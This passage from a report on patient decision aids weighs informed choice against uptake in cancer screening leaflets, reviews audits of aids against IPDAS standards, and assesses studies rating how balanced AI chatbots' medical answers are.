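| Promotional page among the sources | Which company published it | How much it influenced the choice of treatment |
| Trial funded by a manufacturer | The sponsor's name | Unfavourable trials that the company never published |
| Developer's general income | Subscriptions, advertising and partnerships | Any effect on a particular answer |
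| Commercial slant in the training data | Only that it may exist | Its source, direction and size |

The first four lines would be useful because each names a party and connects it to something on the screen. The hospital's line, for example, gives the patient a reason to ask someone else about surveillance. The last two lines would appear unchanged under every answer, so they would help as little as the notice "AI can make mistakes".

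A model also can't reliably report how much an advertisement influenced its answer, as the low rate of acknowledgement in the Mount Sinai study suggests. The researchers recommend that developers ask the model the same questions with and without the promotional material and check whether its recommendations change. Operators' instructions could be tested the same way, but only by someone with access to them.

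## Should screening decision aids aim for informed choice or for uptake?

Public cancer screening programmes, like commercial sponsors, may want a particular answer from the reader. They have nothing to sell, but they usually have attendance goals, and they write to healthy people who did not ask for help. A man with prostate cancer must make a decision, even if it is only to have the cancer monitored, whereas a woman invited for a mammogram can ignore the letter and will probably never have breast cancer.

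The main harm, overdiagnosis of harmless cancers, is also hard to understand, and it usually leads to needless treatment. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* (2025) cites an observation of German gynaecologists in which none mentioned overdiagnosis when women asked about the harms of mammography. It also cites a review in which one in five decision aids on cancer screening omitted overdiagnosis, although IPDAS now treats it as essential.

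### What screening does for 1,000 women

The best-known British figures come from an independent panel, led by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot, that reviewed the evidence on breast screening in 2012. The figures describe women invited to regular screening for 20 years from age 50. The table gives them per 1,000 women instead of the original 10,000.

| Per 1,000 women | Not invited | Invited | Difference |
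|---|---|---|---|
| Learn that they have breast cancer | about 55 | about 68 | 13 more |
| Die of breast cancer | about 21 | about 17 | 4 fewer |

The 13 extra diagnoses are the overdiagnosed cancers, about three for every death prevented. The panel relied on trials from decades earlier and regarded its estimates as uncertain. Other researchers' estimates of the benefit and the harm vary widely.

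The decision is therefore preference-sensitive, because women can reasonably differ on whether a 4 in 1,000 chance of avoiding death from breast cancer is worth a 13 in 1,000 chance of needless treatment.

### How researchers measure informed choice

Most trials use a measure of informed choice that Theresa Marteau and colleagues published in 2001 for prenatal screening. It combines what people know about the test, their attitude to having it, and whether they actually have it.

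| Knowledge | Attitude to the test | Has the test | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Positive | Yes | Informed |
| Good | Negative | No | Informed |
| Good | Positive | No | Uninformed |
| Good | Negative | Yes | Uninformed |
| Poor | Either | Either | Uninformed |

Declining the test can count as a success, so a high score doesn't depend on attendance. But if someone knows the facts, wants the test and loses the kit, their choice counts as uninformed. The measure also doesn't record where an attitude came from. If a one-sided leaflet makes readers enthusiastic and they all attend, their attitudes match their behaviour, and only the knowledge questions can reveal the problem.

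The measured rate of informed choice depends heavily on where researchers draw the line between good and poor knowledge. Ghanouni, Renzi and colleagues (2016), in *Common methods of measuring 'informed choice' in screening participation*, describe a study with 13 knowledge questions. In that study, 88% of participants had made an informed choice if the pass mark was 8 correct answers, but only 19% if it was 13. They recommend reporting the answers to each question, so that readers who care most about overdiagnosis can see how many people understood it. Sprosen, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, still found no consensus on how to define or measure the concept.

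### Three trials with different effects on attendance

*A decision aid to support informed choices about bowel cancer screening* (Smith, Trevena and colleagues, 2010) studied 572 Australians aged 55 to 64 with little formal education. Everyone received a kit to test for hidden blood in the stool. Some also received a decision aid with the outcomes per 1,000 people over ten years, while the others received the government's booklet, which stated that regular testing could cut the risk of dying from bowel cancer "by up to one third".

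For *Effect of evidence based risk information on "informed choice"* (2011), Steckelberg, Hülfenhaus and colleagues sent 1,577 Germans aged 50 to 75 either a 38-page brochure with figures for benefits and harms or the official leaflet, which had no such figures.

*Use of a decision aid including information on overdetection* (Hersch et al., 2015) isolated the effect of telling women about overdiagnosis. In the study, 879 Australian women aged 48 to 50 received one of two decision aids on breast screening. Both covered deaths prevented and false alarms, but only one covered overdiagnosis. The table lists the result for that aid first.

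| Measure | Bowel, Australia | Bowel, Germany | Breast, Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate knowledge | 56% v 19% | 60% v 16% | 29% v 17% |
| Positive attitude | 51% v 65% | 93% v 97% | 69% v 83% |
| Screening | 59% v 75% (had the test) | 72% v 73% (had or planned it) | 74% v 87% (intended to have it) |
| Informed choice | 34% v 12% | 44% v 13% | 24% v 15% |

Knowledge and the rate of informed choice rose in all three trials, although most people who received the fuller information still did not make an informed choice. Attendance fell by 16 percentage points in the first trial and did not change in the second.

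The difference between the two bowel trials may come from the participants. The Germans had volunteered for a study of screening information, and 48% of them had taken the stool test in the previous three years, compared with 36% of those who declined to join. People who test regularly are probably harder to discourage. The German figure also includes planned tests, which people can report without following through. But insurance records for the six months after the mailing also showed no fall, with 18.0% of the brochure group and 16.9% of the leaflet group having the stool test.

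The control materials also differed. The Australian booklet gave the benefit as a relative risk reduction, a format that tends to make treatments more appealing, so some of the gap may have arisen because the booklet made its readers more enthusiastic. Everyone in the trial received either the aid or the booklet, so we can't tell how much the aid lowered attendance and how much the booklet raised it.

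In the breast screening trial, women's intentions were a poor guide to whether they were screened. The follow-up, *Informing women about overdetection in breast cancer screening*, found that women who had read about overdiagnosis still understood screening better after two years, and 55.1% of them had been screened, compared with 56.0% of the others. The margin of error allows for a real fall of about eight points, but the 13-point drop in intentions had mostly or entirely disappeared.

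In the BMJ's online responses to the Australian bowel trial (2010), Paul Hewitson also criticised its cut-off for a positive attitude, which was the sample's median score, 27 out of 30. Someone who scored 4 out of 5 on four questions and 5 out of 5 on the other two would count as having a negative attitude. The researchers reanalysed their data with a more natural cut-off and still found informed choice more common in the aid group (39%) than in the control group (16%).

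Hewitson's other objection was that the two groups understood the basic ideas, such as that the test can miss cancers, equally well. The aid improved only knowledge of the numbers. Understanding the ideas earned at most 4 of the 12 points and the pass mark was 6, so nobody could pass without some numerical knowledge. That is a demanding standard, but a reader who knows that screening prevents deaths and causes false alarms can't weigh one against the other without knowing how many of each there are.

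### Prostate testing and newer evidence

Uptake of the PSA test also fell. The 2017 Cochrane review of decision aids pooled ten trials and found that men who used an aid were 0.88 times as likely to choose the test as men who did not (confidence interval 0.80 to 0.98).

The average effect across cancers is unclear. *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis* (Halvorsrud, Fowler and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials from rich countries with universal health care. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no effect and numbers above 1 mean more of the outcome.

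| Measure | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Decision aids: knowledge | 3.36 | 1.79 to 6.31 |
| Decision aids: informed choice | 3.47 | 1.47 to 8.20 |
| Decision aids: attendance | 0.87 | 0.67 to 1.13 |
| Invitation signed by the person's own doctor: attendance | 1.35 | 1.19 to 1.53 |
| Appointment already booked: attendance | 1.88 | 1.63 to 2.17 |

Results varied a good deal between the decision aid trials, so an average near 1 can combine aids that lowered attendance with aids that raised it. *Patient and Healthcare Provider Barriers in the LDCT Lung Cancer Screening Continuum* (2026) describes a trial in which 37.7% of people who used an aid during a doctor's visit were screened within six months, compared with 21.1% of the control group. Other lung screening trials found no difference.

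The latest trial of a phone app gives little evidence on either goal. In *A Personalised and Gamified Digital Decision Aid for Colorectal Cancer Screening*, Celebrin, Filosa and colleagues (2026) invited people in northern Italy who were due for their first bowel test. Only 1% of them, 248 people, installed the app and enrolled. Attendance was 89.0% among those given quizzes, rewards and a chatbot, and 84.3% among those given plain brochures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 18 people answered the questionnaire after three months, too few to show whether participants had learned anything. The baseline answers are more useful. Before using the app, 93% had a positive attitude to screening, but only 9% knew how much it lowers the risk of dying and 11% understood overdiagnosis.

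However, better information doesn't always make people more sceptical. In *Mammography screening* (2025), Danish participants received information and discussed whether the breast screening programme should continue. The share willing to accept a programme that prevents just one death per 1,000 women over 20 years rose from 25% to 42%.

### Should the leaflet persuade?

Those who want every screening leaflet to be neutral argue from the fact that the programme approaches people who haven't asked for screening. Most of them can't benefit, because they would never have died of the disease, but any of them can have a false alarm, so the organisers should tell them this. Steckelberg and colleagues note that ethics guidelines forbid withholding these facts, even if more people are expected to decline.

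One objection to aiming for informed choice is that lower attendance can lead to more deaths. Suppose a neutral leaflet lowered attendance at breast screening by 16 percentage points, as the aid did in the Australian bowel trial. If benefits and harms shrank in proportion, about one more woman in every 1,000 invited would die of breast cancer over 20 years, and about three fewer would have treatment they did not need. Whether that is a bad trade depends on the same value judgement each woman faces, so a public health official can't settle it by counting only the deaths.

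The best case for persuasion is Bekker's (2010) *Decision aids and uptake of screening*, an editorial on the Australian bowel screening trial. She argues that decision aids suit choices where the evidence is insufficient, preferences are central or the risks are serious, whereas the stool test is known to reduce deaths and participants found the choice easy. She suspects that the aid gave the risks too much space, and that thinking hard about a distasteful test is enough to put some people off. She proposes "informed uptake", which means stating the facts clearly while encouraging people to take the test. Abhyankar and colleagues would allow such material where the benefit is high and the risk low, but suggest calling it a "health promotion tool" so that nobody confuses it with a decision aid.

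Using a separate name preserves the standards for decision aids, but people receive only one leaflet with their invitation, and few will know that a "health promotion tool" follows different rules. It would be more honest to state on the first page that the health service recommends the test and wants people to take it. Someone also has to decide which tests have enough benefit to justify promoting uptake, and the body that runs a programme is badly placed to judge its own. Participants found the choice easy, but this is weak evidence for the approach because a choice feels easy to someone who has heard only one side.

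Screening leaflets go to people with opposite biases. Many overestimate the test's benefit, while others avoid the test out of disgust or fear. Some ethicists would slant an aid to offset readers' existing biases, but a single leaflet can't do that for both groups, because the first would need a slant against the test and the second a slant towards it.

Programmes can often raise attendance without changing the information they give. Bekker suggests adding disposable gloves to the stool kit, and Halvorsrud and colleagues found that simpler tests increased attendance (odds ratio 1.26). Such measures mainly help people who already want the test. Neutral information with easy access therefore seems better than a persuasive leaflet, at least where screening prevents a few deaths per 1,000 people.

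### How England rewrote its leaflet

England had to choose between these positions in practice. Critics had complained for years that the breast programme's leaflet promoted attendance and did not explain overdiagnosis. After the 2012 review, researchers at King's College London led the work on a new one, which the programme introduced in 2013. It explains that screening saves about 1 life for every 200 women screened, and that about 3 in 200 are diagnosed with a cancer that would never have become life-threatening. (These rates are slightly higher than those in the table above because they cover women who attend, not all who are invited.)

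According to Ghanouni and colleagues, academics generally wanted full explanations of the scientific caveats during drafting, while potential users found these distracting. Users' preferences also vary. In one survey, a large majority of older British adults wanted all the available information on risks and benefits, but in other research some people wanted to limit or omit information about the risks so that others would not be put off screening.

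The National Health Service now calls screening "a personal choice and one which only you can make". Yet women in England receive the leaflet with a letter that gives them an appointment date and time, and booking appointments in advance is one of the most effective ways to raise attendance. The default is therefore to attend, even though the text is neutral. This is defensible because a woman can cancel and the booking doesn't distort any fact, but it still steers women who never open the leaflet towards screening.

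Some women do act on information about overdiagnosis. Jeffers, Pilnick and Armstrong (2024), in *Decisions to decline breast screening and/or breast cancer treatment*, interviewed 20 who had refused screening, further tests or treatment because of it. They recruited partly through online forums, so the study can't show how common such refusals are.

### What should an AI assistant answer?

A developer faces the same choice in deciding how an assistant should answer a user who asks whether to go for a mammogram. If the assistant only repeats the official recommendation, it supports a programme that experts have reviewed, but it makes the trade-off for the user. If it gives only the figures, it leaves out the health service's advice to go, which the user may want to know.

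An AI assistant can give both the recommendation and the figures if it says whose recommendation it is. It could tell a woman that the national programme invites women her age, give the deaths prevented and the cancers overdiagnosed per 1,000, and ask which matters more to her. Naming the source is important because official advice differs between countries. Celebrin and colleagues note that bowel screening starts at 45 in American guidelines and at 50 in the Italian programme, so an assistant that treated local advice as medical fact would give a 47-year-old opposite answers in the two countries.

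An AI developer also has less right to persuade than a health service does. A ministry that promotes screening is accountable to voters and pays for the treatment that follows. A company that trained its model to encourage screening would influence people in many countries without either obligation.

Neutrality would be wrong for some questions that only sound like a choice about screening. Screening figures apply to people without symptoms, so someone who has noticed blood in their stool needs to see a doctor instead of weighing those figures. A user who asks how to post the test kit has probably decided already, so a lecture on overdiagnosis would be unwelcome, though the assistant should answer fully if asked about harms.

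Unlike a leaflet, an assistant can also address a user's existing biases. It can ask how many deaths the user thinks screening prevents and correct that estimate, whether too high or too low. It should ask rather than guess from the wording of the user's question, because a wrong guess would lead it to slant the information.

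## Do published decision aids meet the standards, and do higher scores mean better decisions?

Many published decision aids fall short of the IPDAS criteria, usually because they lack details such as an update policy or a funding statement. Nearly all of them meet the standard for balance, but raters assess balance with a single overall judgement. It is uncertain whether higher scores lead to better decisions. The most direct test found a link, but it nearly vanished once the researchers controlled for what patients already knew.

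### Audits of published aids

Durand, Witt and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum standards for the certification of patient decision support interventions*, applied the 2013 criteria to 30 English-language aids already tested in randomised trials. Two trained raters scored each aid, and an aid met a criterion if it scored at least 3 out of 4. Twenty-five aids met all six qualifying criteria. Three of the other five were meant for consultations, in which a clinician would normally explain more aloud. Only three of the 30 also met every certification criterion.

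All three aids came from the Informed Medical Decisions Foundation, which paid for part of the study. That is a reason for caution, although two other aids from the Foundation failed and the funding agreement guaranteed the researchers' independence.

*Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health* applied the newer version 5.0 criteria to 51 free online aids, most of them about heart conditions or treatments that affect the risk of stroke. Two reviewers marked each essential criterion as present, absent or unclear, and "unclear" counted as a failure. Twenty-four aids (47%) met all seven essential criteria that apply to every decision, and the worst met only one.

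| Share of aids that met the criterion | 30 aids from trials (2013 criteria) | 51 brain and heart aids (version 5.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | No figure | 96% |
| Best available evidence | Not a criterion | 88% |
| Publication date | No figure | 86% |
| Users' part in development | Not a certification criterion | 84% |
| Citations | 53% | 80% |
| Funding source | 70% | 76% |
| Update policy | 17% | 67% |
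| Uncertainty around probabilities | 60% | No longer essential |
| All of the above that applied | 10% | 47% |

The rise from 10% to 47% doesn't show that aids became nearly five times as likely to be good, because the criteria changed, many of the older aids came out before the first IPDAS checklist, and the newer scan admitted only aids that already met the qualifying criteria. Changes in individual items are more informative, and the large rise in update policies suggests that developers have adopted some of the rules.

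Most of the failures would be easy to fix. Durand and colleagues calculated that adding an update policy, citations and a funding statement would have raised the pass rate in their sample from 10% to 37%, and that a statement about uncertainty would have raised it to 57%. Developers could even have put this information in a background document. A failing aid can therefore pass without any change to what it tells patients about their options. An AI assistant asked to draft an aid could supply most of the missing lines even if all its figures were wrong.

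The criteria for screening aids were harder to meet. Five of the nine screening aids in the 2015 sample did not explain what happens when a test finds something that would never have caused problems (overdiagnosis). Durand and colleagues suggested reviewing the screening criteria because so few aids met them. But a low pass rate can also mean that the aids leave out information they should include, and version 5.0 kept the overdiagnosis criterion.

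In the latest audit, *Decision aids for thrombolytic therapy in acute ischemic stroke*, Li, Zang and colleagues (2026) found nine aids for patients or relatives who have to decide within minutes whether to accept a clot-dissolving drug. Only three met all six qualifying criteria, and none met every applicable certification criterion.

German-language decision aids for cancer also scored poorly, on a different scale. Möller, Josfeld and colleagues (2023), in *The quality of German-language patient decision aids*, searched the web as a patient might and found 22 aids among 200 links. They scored the aids with their own 42-item tool, which combines the 2006 IPDAS checklist with German criteria for patient information. The aids earned an average of 57.5% of the available points, ranging from 33% to 79%. They did best on screening information (83%) and layout (74%), and averaged 35% on transparency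 about funding and providers.

Longer aids scored higher. Those with more than 30 pages averaged 68%, and those with five pages or fewer averaged 42%, though there were only five long aids and three short ones. A checklist of this kind tends to reward length because nearly every item credits additional content and few penalise an aid for making the important number hard to find. Möller and colleagues point out that the longer aids could overwhelm readers.

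### Why nearly every aid passes on balance

A rater can check for a funding statement by finding one line of text, but checking for balance requires reading the whole aid, comparing how it treats each option, and giving a single score based on the overall impression. A misleading number may not change that impression if the tone is neutral and the aid lists pros and cons for each option.

The 2009 scoring instrument, IPDASi, gave raters slightly more guidance. Elwyn and colleagues included an item on showing positive and negative features in equal detail, with "similar fonts, order, and display of statistical information" as examples, all of which a rater could in principle check. On a separate item, raters scored whether the aid gave balanced information about probabilities, to limit framing bias. The essential criterion in version 5.0 covers all of this and more in one phrase, "in a balanced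 manner".

The selection of aids also helps to explain the 96%. The scan included only aids that described both the benefits and the harms of the options, which excluded the most one-sided documents. Most of the developers were nonprofit medical organisations, research teams or national health bodies, and their aids may really have been even-handed.

But audits that count specific features find many more gaps. Richter and colleagues recorded how each aid in their study presented its risks. They included only Dutch aids that met the qualifying criteria, so the study gives no pass rate. Most of the features in the table correspond to enhancing criteria in version 5.0.

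| Feature | Dutch aids, out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Gives risks as numbers | 160 |
| States which group of patients the numbers apply to | 143 |
| Puts numbers in tables or icon arrays, not only in text | 107 |
| Gives a time frame | 68 |
| Gives a range to show uncertainty | 58 |
| Words the same risk both positively and negatively | 10 |
| Compares the risk with other risks | 0 |

The figure of 10 comes from a strict definition. An icon array shows both the people who have a stroke and those who don't, but Richter and colleagues counted it only if the text also described both groups. Still, 66 aids described risks only in negative terms. Earlier experiments found that this can steer readers towards preventive treatment and away from surgery. A rater could easily miss the imbalance because each sentence is accurate.

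The Dutch, brain and heart audits cover mostly different aids, so they don't prove that the same aids pass the general test and fail the specific ones. To find out, researchers would have to apply both kinds of test to one sample. They would also have to check each aid against a full list of options and outcomes, as Gheondea-Eladi did for 20 aids.

### How far raters agree

In the original test of IPDASi, trained raters agreed fairly well on total scores (0.80 out of 1). But all eight raters were researchers in the field, and Elwyn and colleagues warned that people with other backgrounds might do worse. They estimated that a score was imprecise by 6.6 points out of 100 for two of these raters, and by 13.1 points for a single rater whose scoring habits were unknown. Rating a simple leaflet takes about two hours, and rating a multimedia website takes at least eight.

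Some raters are harsher than others. In the 2015 audit, one of the four raters scored aids 4.6 points below the average, while another scored them 2.4 points above it. The same aid's score could therefore differ by 7 points depending on which of the two rated it, even before random disagreement. Researchers can adjust total scores for this, as Durand and colleagues did, but harshness matters more when there is a pass mark, because an aid fails if its final score on a single criterion is a harsh rater's 2 instead of a mild rater's 3.

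Raters agreed less consistently in the German audit. It used Kendall's W, which measures how similarly raters rank things on a scale from 0 to 1. W was 0.66 for all four raters, which Möller and colleagues considered reasonable. The two medical students agreed closely (0.91) and the two doctors much less (0.61). On the formal criteria, the doctors' W was only 0.45. Two people ranking at random would average 0.5, so the doctors agreed no better than chance on those criteria.

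The figures for individual aids may also be unreliable. The top-ranked aid has an overall score of 79%, but it scored 70% for content and 52% for form. At least one of these published numbers must be wrong, because the overall score combines the other two and can't be higher than both.

None of these audits gives a separate agreement figure for balance. The brain and heart scan reports no agreement figures, and a third reviewer settled disagreements. Even a high rate of simple agreement on balance would mean little, because two raters who each passed 96% of aids at random would agree about 92% of the time (0.96² + 0.04²). A proper test would need a sample with many slanted aids, perhaps including some that the researchers had slanted on purpose.

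### Do aids with higher scores work better?

One of the nine stroke aids is a Chinese manual that puts good news about the clot-dissolving drug first and the risks and costs last. It met only three of the six qualifying criteria. In a study of 94 patients, agreement to treatment rose when staff used it. A hospital that wants faster treatment could call this a success, and it may well be one for most eligible patients, but the result doesn't show that families made better-informed choices.

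A fairer test compares an aid's scores with what patients know after reading it. In 2009, Elwyn and colleagues suggested testing whether aids that scored badly on presenting probabilities left patients knowing less about those probabilities. Gentles, Stacey and colleagues (2013) ran such a test in *Factors explaining the heterogeneity of effects of patient decision aids on knowledge*, using trials from the Cochrane review of decision aids.

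In 17 trials, one group received an aid with probabilities and the control group received no probabilities. Both groups then answered questions about the chances of particular outcomes. People who had used an aid were 1.80 times as likely to answer correctly (confidence interval 1.51 to 2.16), but the effect ranged from 1.12 times to 5.28 times across trials.

One candidate was the quality of the aid. Trained raters had scored 16 of the 17 aids on the eight IPDASi items about probabilities, such as whether the aid gave event rates, a time period and a common denominator. Gentles and colleagues converted these scores to percentages and fitted a line through the trials, giving more weight to the more precise ones. They measured the effect as an odds ratio. The odds are the number of people who know the answer divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio divides the odds in the aid group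 by those in the control group. The line was

ln(odds ratio) = 0.25 + 0.013 × score

By this formula, an aid scoring 33% would roughly double the odds of a correct answer, and one with a perfect score would multiply them by nearly five. The link was statistically significant (P = 0.037), and the score accounted for 28% of the variation between trials (R² = 0.28).

However, the trials of high-scoring and low-scoring aids had very different control groups. The table sorts the 16 trials by the aid's score. The last column is calculated from the control group's results and the published effects.

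| Score on the probability items | Trials | Controls who knew the answers | Odds ratio | Aid users who knew the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% to 100% | 5 | 16% to 29% | 3.1 to 6.9 | 37% to 67% |
| 46% to 83% | 8 | 8% to 54% | 1.6 to 10.3 | 30% to 71% |
| 33% to 38% | 3 | 58% to 77% | 1.5 to 2.9 | 74% to 90% |

The trials asked different questions about different diseases, so we can't fairly compare the aids by their effects or by how much their users ended up knowing (the last column). The best-scoring aids had large effects, but in trials where few people knew the answers without help. The worst-scoring aids had small effects in trials where most people already knew the answers, and their users ended up knowing the most.

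Of two aids on prostate cancer screening, one scored 54% and had the largest effect of all, raising correct answers from 10% to about 53%. The other scored 83% and raised them from 47% to about 68%. The different starting points can explain why the lower-scoring aid had the larger effect.

This is partly arithmetic, because if 77% of the control group answer correctly, an aid can make a correct answer at most 1.3 times as likely. This analysis used odds ratios, which have no such ceiling. Gentles and colleagues also corrected for the control group's result being part of the effect measure, and the pattern remained. The control group's knowledge alone accounted for 52% of the variation (P = 0.001), nearly twice as much as the score did.

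In a model that included both explanations, the control group's knowledge remained significant (P = 0.018) but the score did not (P = 0.561). Together they accounted for 54% of the variation, almost no more than the control group's knowledge explained alone.

An aid's quality may still matter, because sixteen trials are too few to separate two such closely linked factors and could easily miss a moderate effect. The control group's score may also reflect how hard the questions were instead of how little people knew. Researchers testing an aid that gives exact figures may ask for those figures, which people can't guess, while researchers testing an aid that calls a risk "low" may ask an easier question. Better aids would then be tested with harder questions, and the analysis could hide a real benefit or show a false one. Gentles and colleagues could not check this because most of the trials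 had not published their questions.

An earlier Cochrane analysis found that aids giving probabilities as numbers improved knowledge more than aids giving them in words. This is evidence about a specific feature, which a total score can't provide. But this analysis, too, compares different trials, so the groups that saw numbers may have differed from the others in what they knew beforehand.

Even a strong link would have answered only part of the question, because the analysis covered only the eight items on probabilities and measured whether people knew the probabilities. An aid can teach someone the right numbers and still push them towards one option. *Features of Computer-Based Decision Aids*, a later review, looked at individual features instead of scores, but pooled results only for knowledge and decisional conflict. To test whether scores predict good decisions, researchers would have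 to compare aids' scores with the share of people whose choices match their values, which far fewer trials have measured.

### Should the standards rest on trials?

Some researchers doubt that IPDAS should impose its criteria when there is so little evidence that they improve decisions. Sheridan (2022), in *Translating Evidence Updates to International Standards*, argues that a criterion should be compulsory only if there is moderate or high certainty that its benefits substantially outweigh its harms and costs. Without such evidence, a standard could make aids worse. For example, a required section might make an aid so long that readers give up before they reach the figures.

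Part of Sheridan's complaint is that, in some of the reviews published in 2021, the IPDAS reviewers asked what developers usually do or what experts believe is best, not what works best. In other reviews, they combined studies of very different designs. Sheridan accepts that the current standards may be right but wants more certainty before anyone has to follow them.

Sheridan thinks researchers can, with some ingenuity, run a trial for every rule, despite the common objection that they can't. They would vary one component at a time, then combine the successful ones in a new aid for further testing. Some of the tamoxifen experiments varied a single component by showing women the same aid with the risks either before or after the benefits. Such trials avoid the problem in the analysis by Gentles and colleagues, because randomly assigned groups start with similar knowledge and everyone answers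 the same questions.

The better defence of IPDAS is that some criteria are ethical minimums. Patients are entitled to know that a treatment can harm them and that they have other options, even if knowing this doesn't improve their questionnaire scores. If a trial found that people were happier with their decision to have surgery when they hadn't read about incontinence, that wouldn't justify leaving it out of decision aids. Readers are likewise entitled to know when a manufacturer paid for an aid, even though disclosure has not been shown to protect anyone.

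But this defence covers only some of the rules. It justifies listing the options and harms, citing the evidence and naming the funder, but not step-by-step guidance or a values clarification exercise, whose purpose is to help people decide. If these don't help, developers have no reason to include them. Trials can also help developers decide how to carry out an ethical rule. They can't settle whether an aid should disclose its funder, but they can test whether readers notice the statement and what they conclude from it.

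The IPDAS tiers do not fit either position very well. The rules on presenting probabilities have some of the best experimental support, particularly those on common denominators and graphics that show the whole group, yet all of them are optional. The compulsory tier consists mostly of rules that voters considered important for preventing bias. Applying Sheridan's test would not simply swap the two sets of rules, because most experiments on format measured understanding or intentions, not whether people made better choices.

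One trial could address much of this dispute. Researchers could take an aid that meets only the qualifying and essential criteria, write a second version that also meets the enhancing criteria on probabilities, and randomly assign patients facing the decision to one or the other. If more of the patients given the second version made informed choices that matched their values, that would be a strong reason to make some of those criteria compulsory.

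## How balanced are the medical answers of AI assistants?

AI assistants usually set out several treatment options with their pros and cons. They are worse at giving sources, describing uncertainty and explaining what happens without treatment. Most of the evidence comes from checklists designed for leaflets, so it shows little about how the assistants express risks or how their answers change over a conversation.

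### Five AI-written aids for endometriosis

Endometriosis is a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, which can cause chronic pain and infertility. No treatment works best for everyone, so the choice depends heavily on what the patient wants. In *Digital Patient Decision Aids for Endometriosis Management*, Pittet, Delvallée and colleagues (2026) gave the prompt "Generate a patient decision aid for individuals with endometriosis" to the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Claude (Sonnet 4.5), Gemini (2.5 Flash), Copilot and Perplexity on 17 October 2025. They scored the five results, along with five aids by health experts, on the 2013 IPDAS criteria.

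| Criterion | Tier in 2013 | Expert-made aids that met it (of 5) | AI-written aids that met it (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the condition | Qualifying | 5 | 5 |
| States the decision | Qualifying | 5 | 5 |
| Describes the options | Qualifying | 5 | 5 |
| Describes positive features | Qualifying | 5 | 4 |
| Describes negative features | Qualifying | 5 | 4 |
| Describes what the consequences are like to live with | Qualifying | 2 | 0 |
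| Gives equal detail on pros and cons | Certification | 3 | 4 |
| Cites the evidence | Certification | 1 | 1 |
| Gives a production or publication date | Certification | 5 | 0 |
| Gives an update policy | Certification | 2 | 0 |
| Describes the uncertainty around probabilities | Certification | 3 | 0 |
| States the funding source | Certification | 2 | 0 |

Four of the five AI aids met the same six of the 12 criteria. The expert-made aids met between six and ten, and none of the ten aids met every certification criterion. Perplexity's marks are doubtful because the paper's table shows its aid failing on both positive and negative features, but according to the text, all five AI aids gave advantages and disadvantages.

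The AI aids did slightly better than the experts' aids on equal detail, the 2013 criterion for balance. But each group had only five aids, so a difference of one aid means very little, and the reviewers had no formal training in applying the criteria. Balance is also one of the easiest criteria to pass, as *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health* showed.

Some of the missing items, such as the date, are formalities. The lack of any statement about uncertainty is more serious, because four of the AI aids included complementary therapies, many of which have limited evidence. Only one expert-made aid covered such therapies. Including them makes an aid more complete, but readers tend to assume that evidence is good unless told otherwise, so they may think a poorly studied therapy has as much support as a hormone treatment.

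Under version 5.0, the AI aids would score better on one criterion, the one about living with the consequences. An aid can now meet it by asking readers what matters most to them, and four of the five AI aids did that.

Pittet and colleagues chose a short prompt to imitate a first-time user, and they present the comparison as exploratory. But few patients know the term "patient decision aid", and the term probably leads a model to list options with pros and cons. Someone who asks "Should I have a hysterectomy?" may get a less balanced answer. The researchers also prompted each assistant only once, with no follow-up questions, so the results don't show how much its answers vary.

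### What DISCERN measures

Most studies of chatbot answers use DISCERN, a questionnaire for rating written information about treatment choices. It has 16 questions, each scored from 1 to 5, so totals range from 16 to 80. Eight questions cover reliability, including whether the text names its sources, is "balanced and unbiased" and mentions areas of uncertainty. Seven cover treatment, including the benefits and risks of each option and what would happen without treatment. The last is an overall rating.

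None of the 16 questions requires a number. An answer could score well on risks by stating that surgery "often" causes erection problems, or on benefits by citing "43% fewer metastases".

Al-Khanaty, Santucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quality and Usability of Prostate Cancer Information Generated by Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, put ten questions to ChatGPT 5.2, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, apparently in January 2026. Two urologists rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The median score was 56.5, and the chatbots' averages ran from 52.5 (Claude) to 61 (Copilot). These figures rest on only ten scores, one from each urologist for each chatbot. The two scores for Gemini differed by nine points, about the same as the gap between the highest and lowest averages.

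The answers scored well on relevance and on acknowledging several treatments. They scored lower on sources, further support, uncertainty and outcomes without treatment. The researchers removed all links to hide which chatbot had written each answer, which may partly explain the low scores for sources. The low scores for outcomes without treatment matter more, because readers need that baseline to judge how much a treatment would benefit them.

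An older model shows much the same pattern. In *Exploring the Role of AI in Managing Treatment Recommendations for Lymphedema* (Fabi, Egli and colleagues, 2026), 67 clinicians rated the advice GPT-4o gave in December 2024 on six invented cases of lymphedema, a chronic swelling caused by poor drainage of fluid. They used an adapted DISCERN scale from 1 to 9.

| Question | Average score, from 1 to 9 |
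|---|---|
| Makes clear that there may be several treatment options | 6.8 |
| Describes the benefits | 6.8 |
| Describes the risks | 6.6 |
| Is balanced and unbiased | 5.8 |
| Mentions areas of uncertainty | 4.1 |
| Describes what happens without treatment | 3.5 |
| Names its sources | 3.2 |
| Gives the dates of its sources | 2.7 |

The clinicians knew that ChatGPT had written the advice, which was meant for professionals. Patients might judge an answer to their own question differently.

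### Why the scores are hard to compare

Researchers adapt DISCERN in ways that change the result. *Assessing the quality and readability of patient education materials on chemotherapy cardiotoxicity* (Stephenson-Moe, Behers and colleagues, 2025) dropped three questions on sources and further support because chatbots do not routinely provide references. The four chatbots, tested in August 2024 with models such as ChatGPT 3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, averaged 4.2 out of 5 on the remaining questions, which the paper called high quality. The lowest mark on the three dropped questions would have reduced the average to about 3.6, or 57 out of 80, almost the same as the prostate cancer result that Al-Khanaty and colleagues called moderate.

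All four chatbots in that study also got top marks for being balanced and unbiased, but the lowest marks for describing the risks of each treatment. Leaving out harms fails both of the IPDAS researchers' definitions of balance, so the raters seem to have judged the tone of the answers instead.

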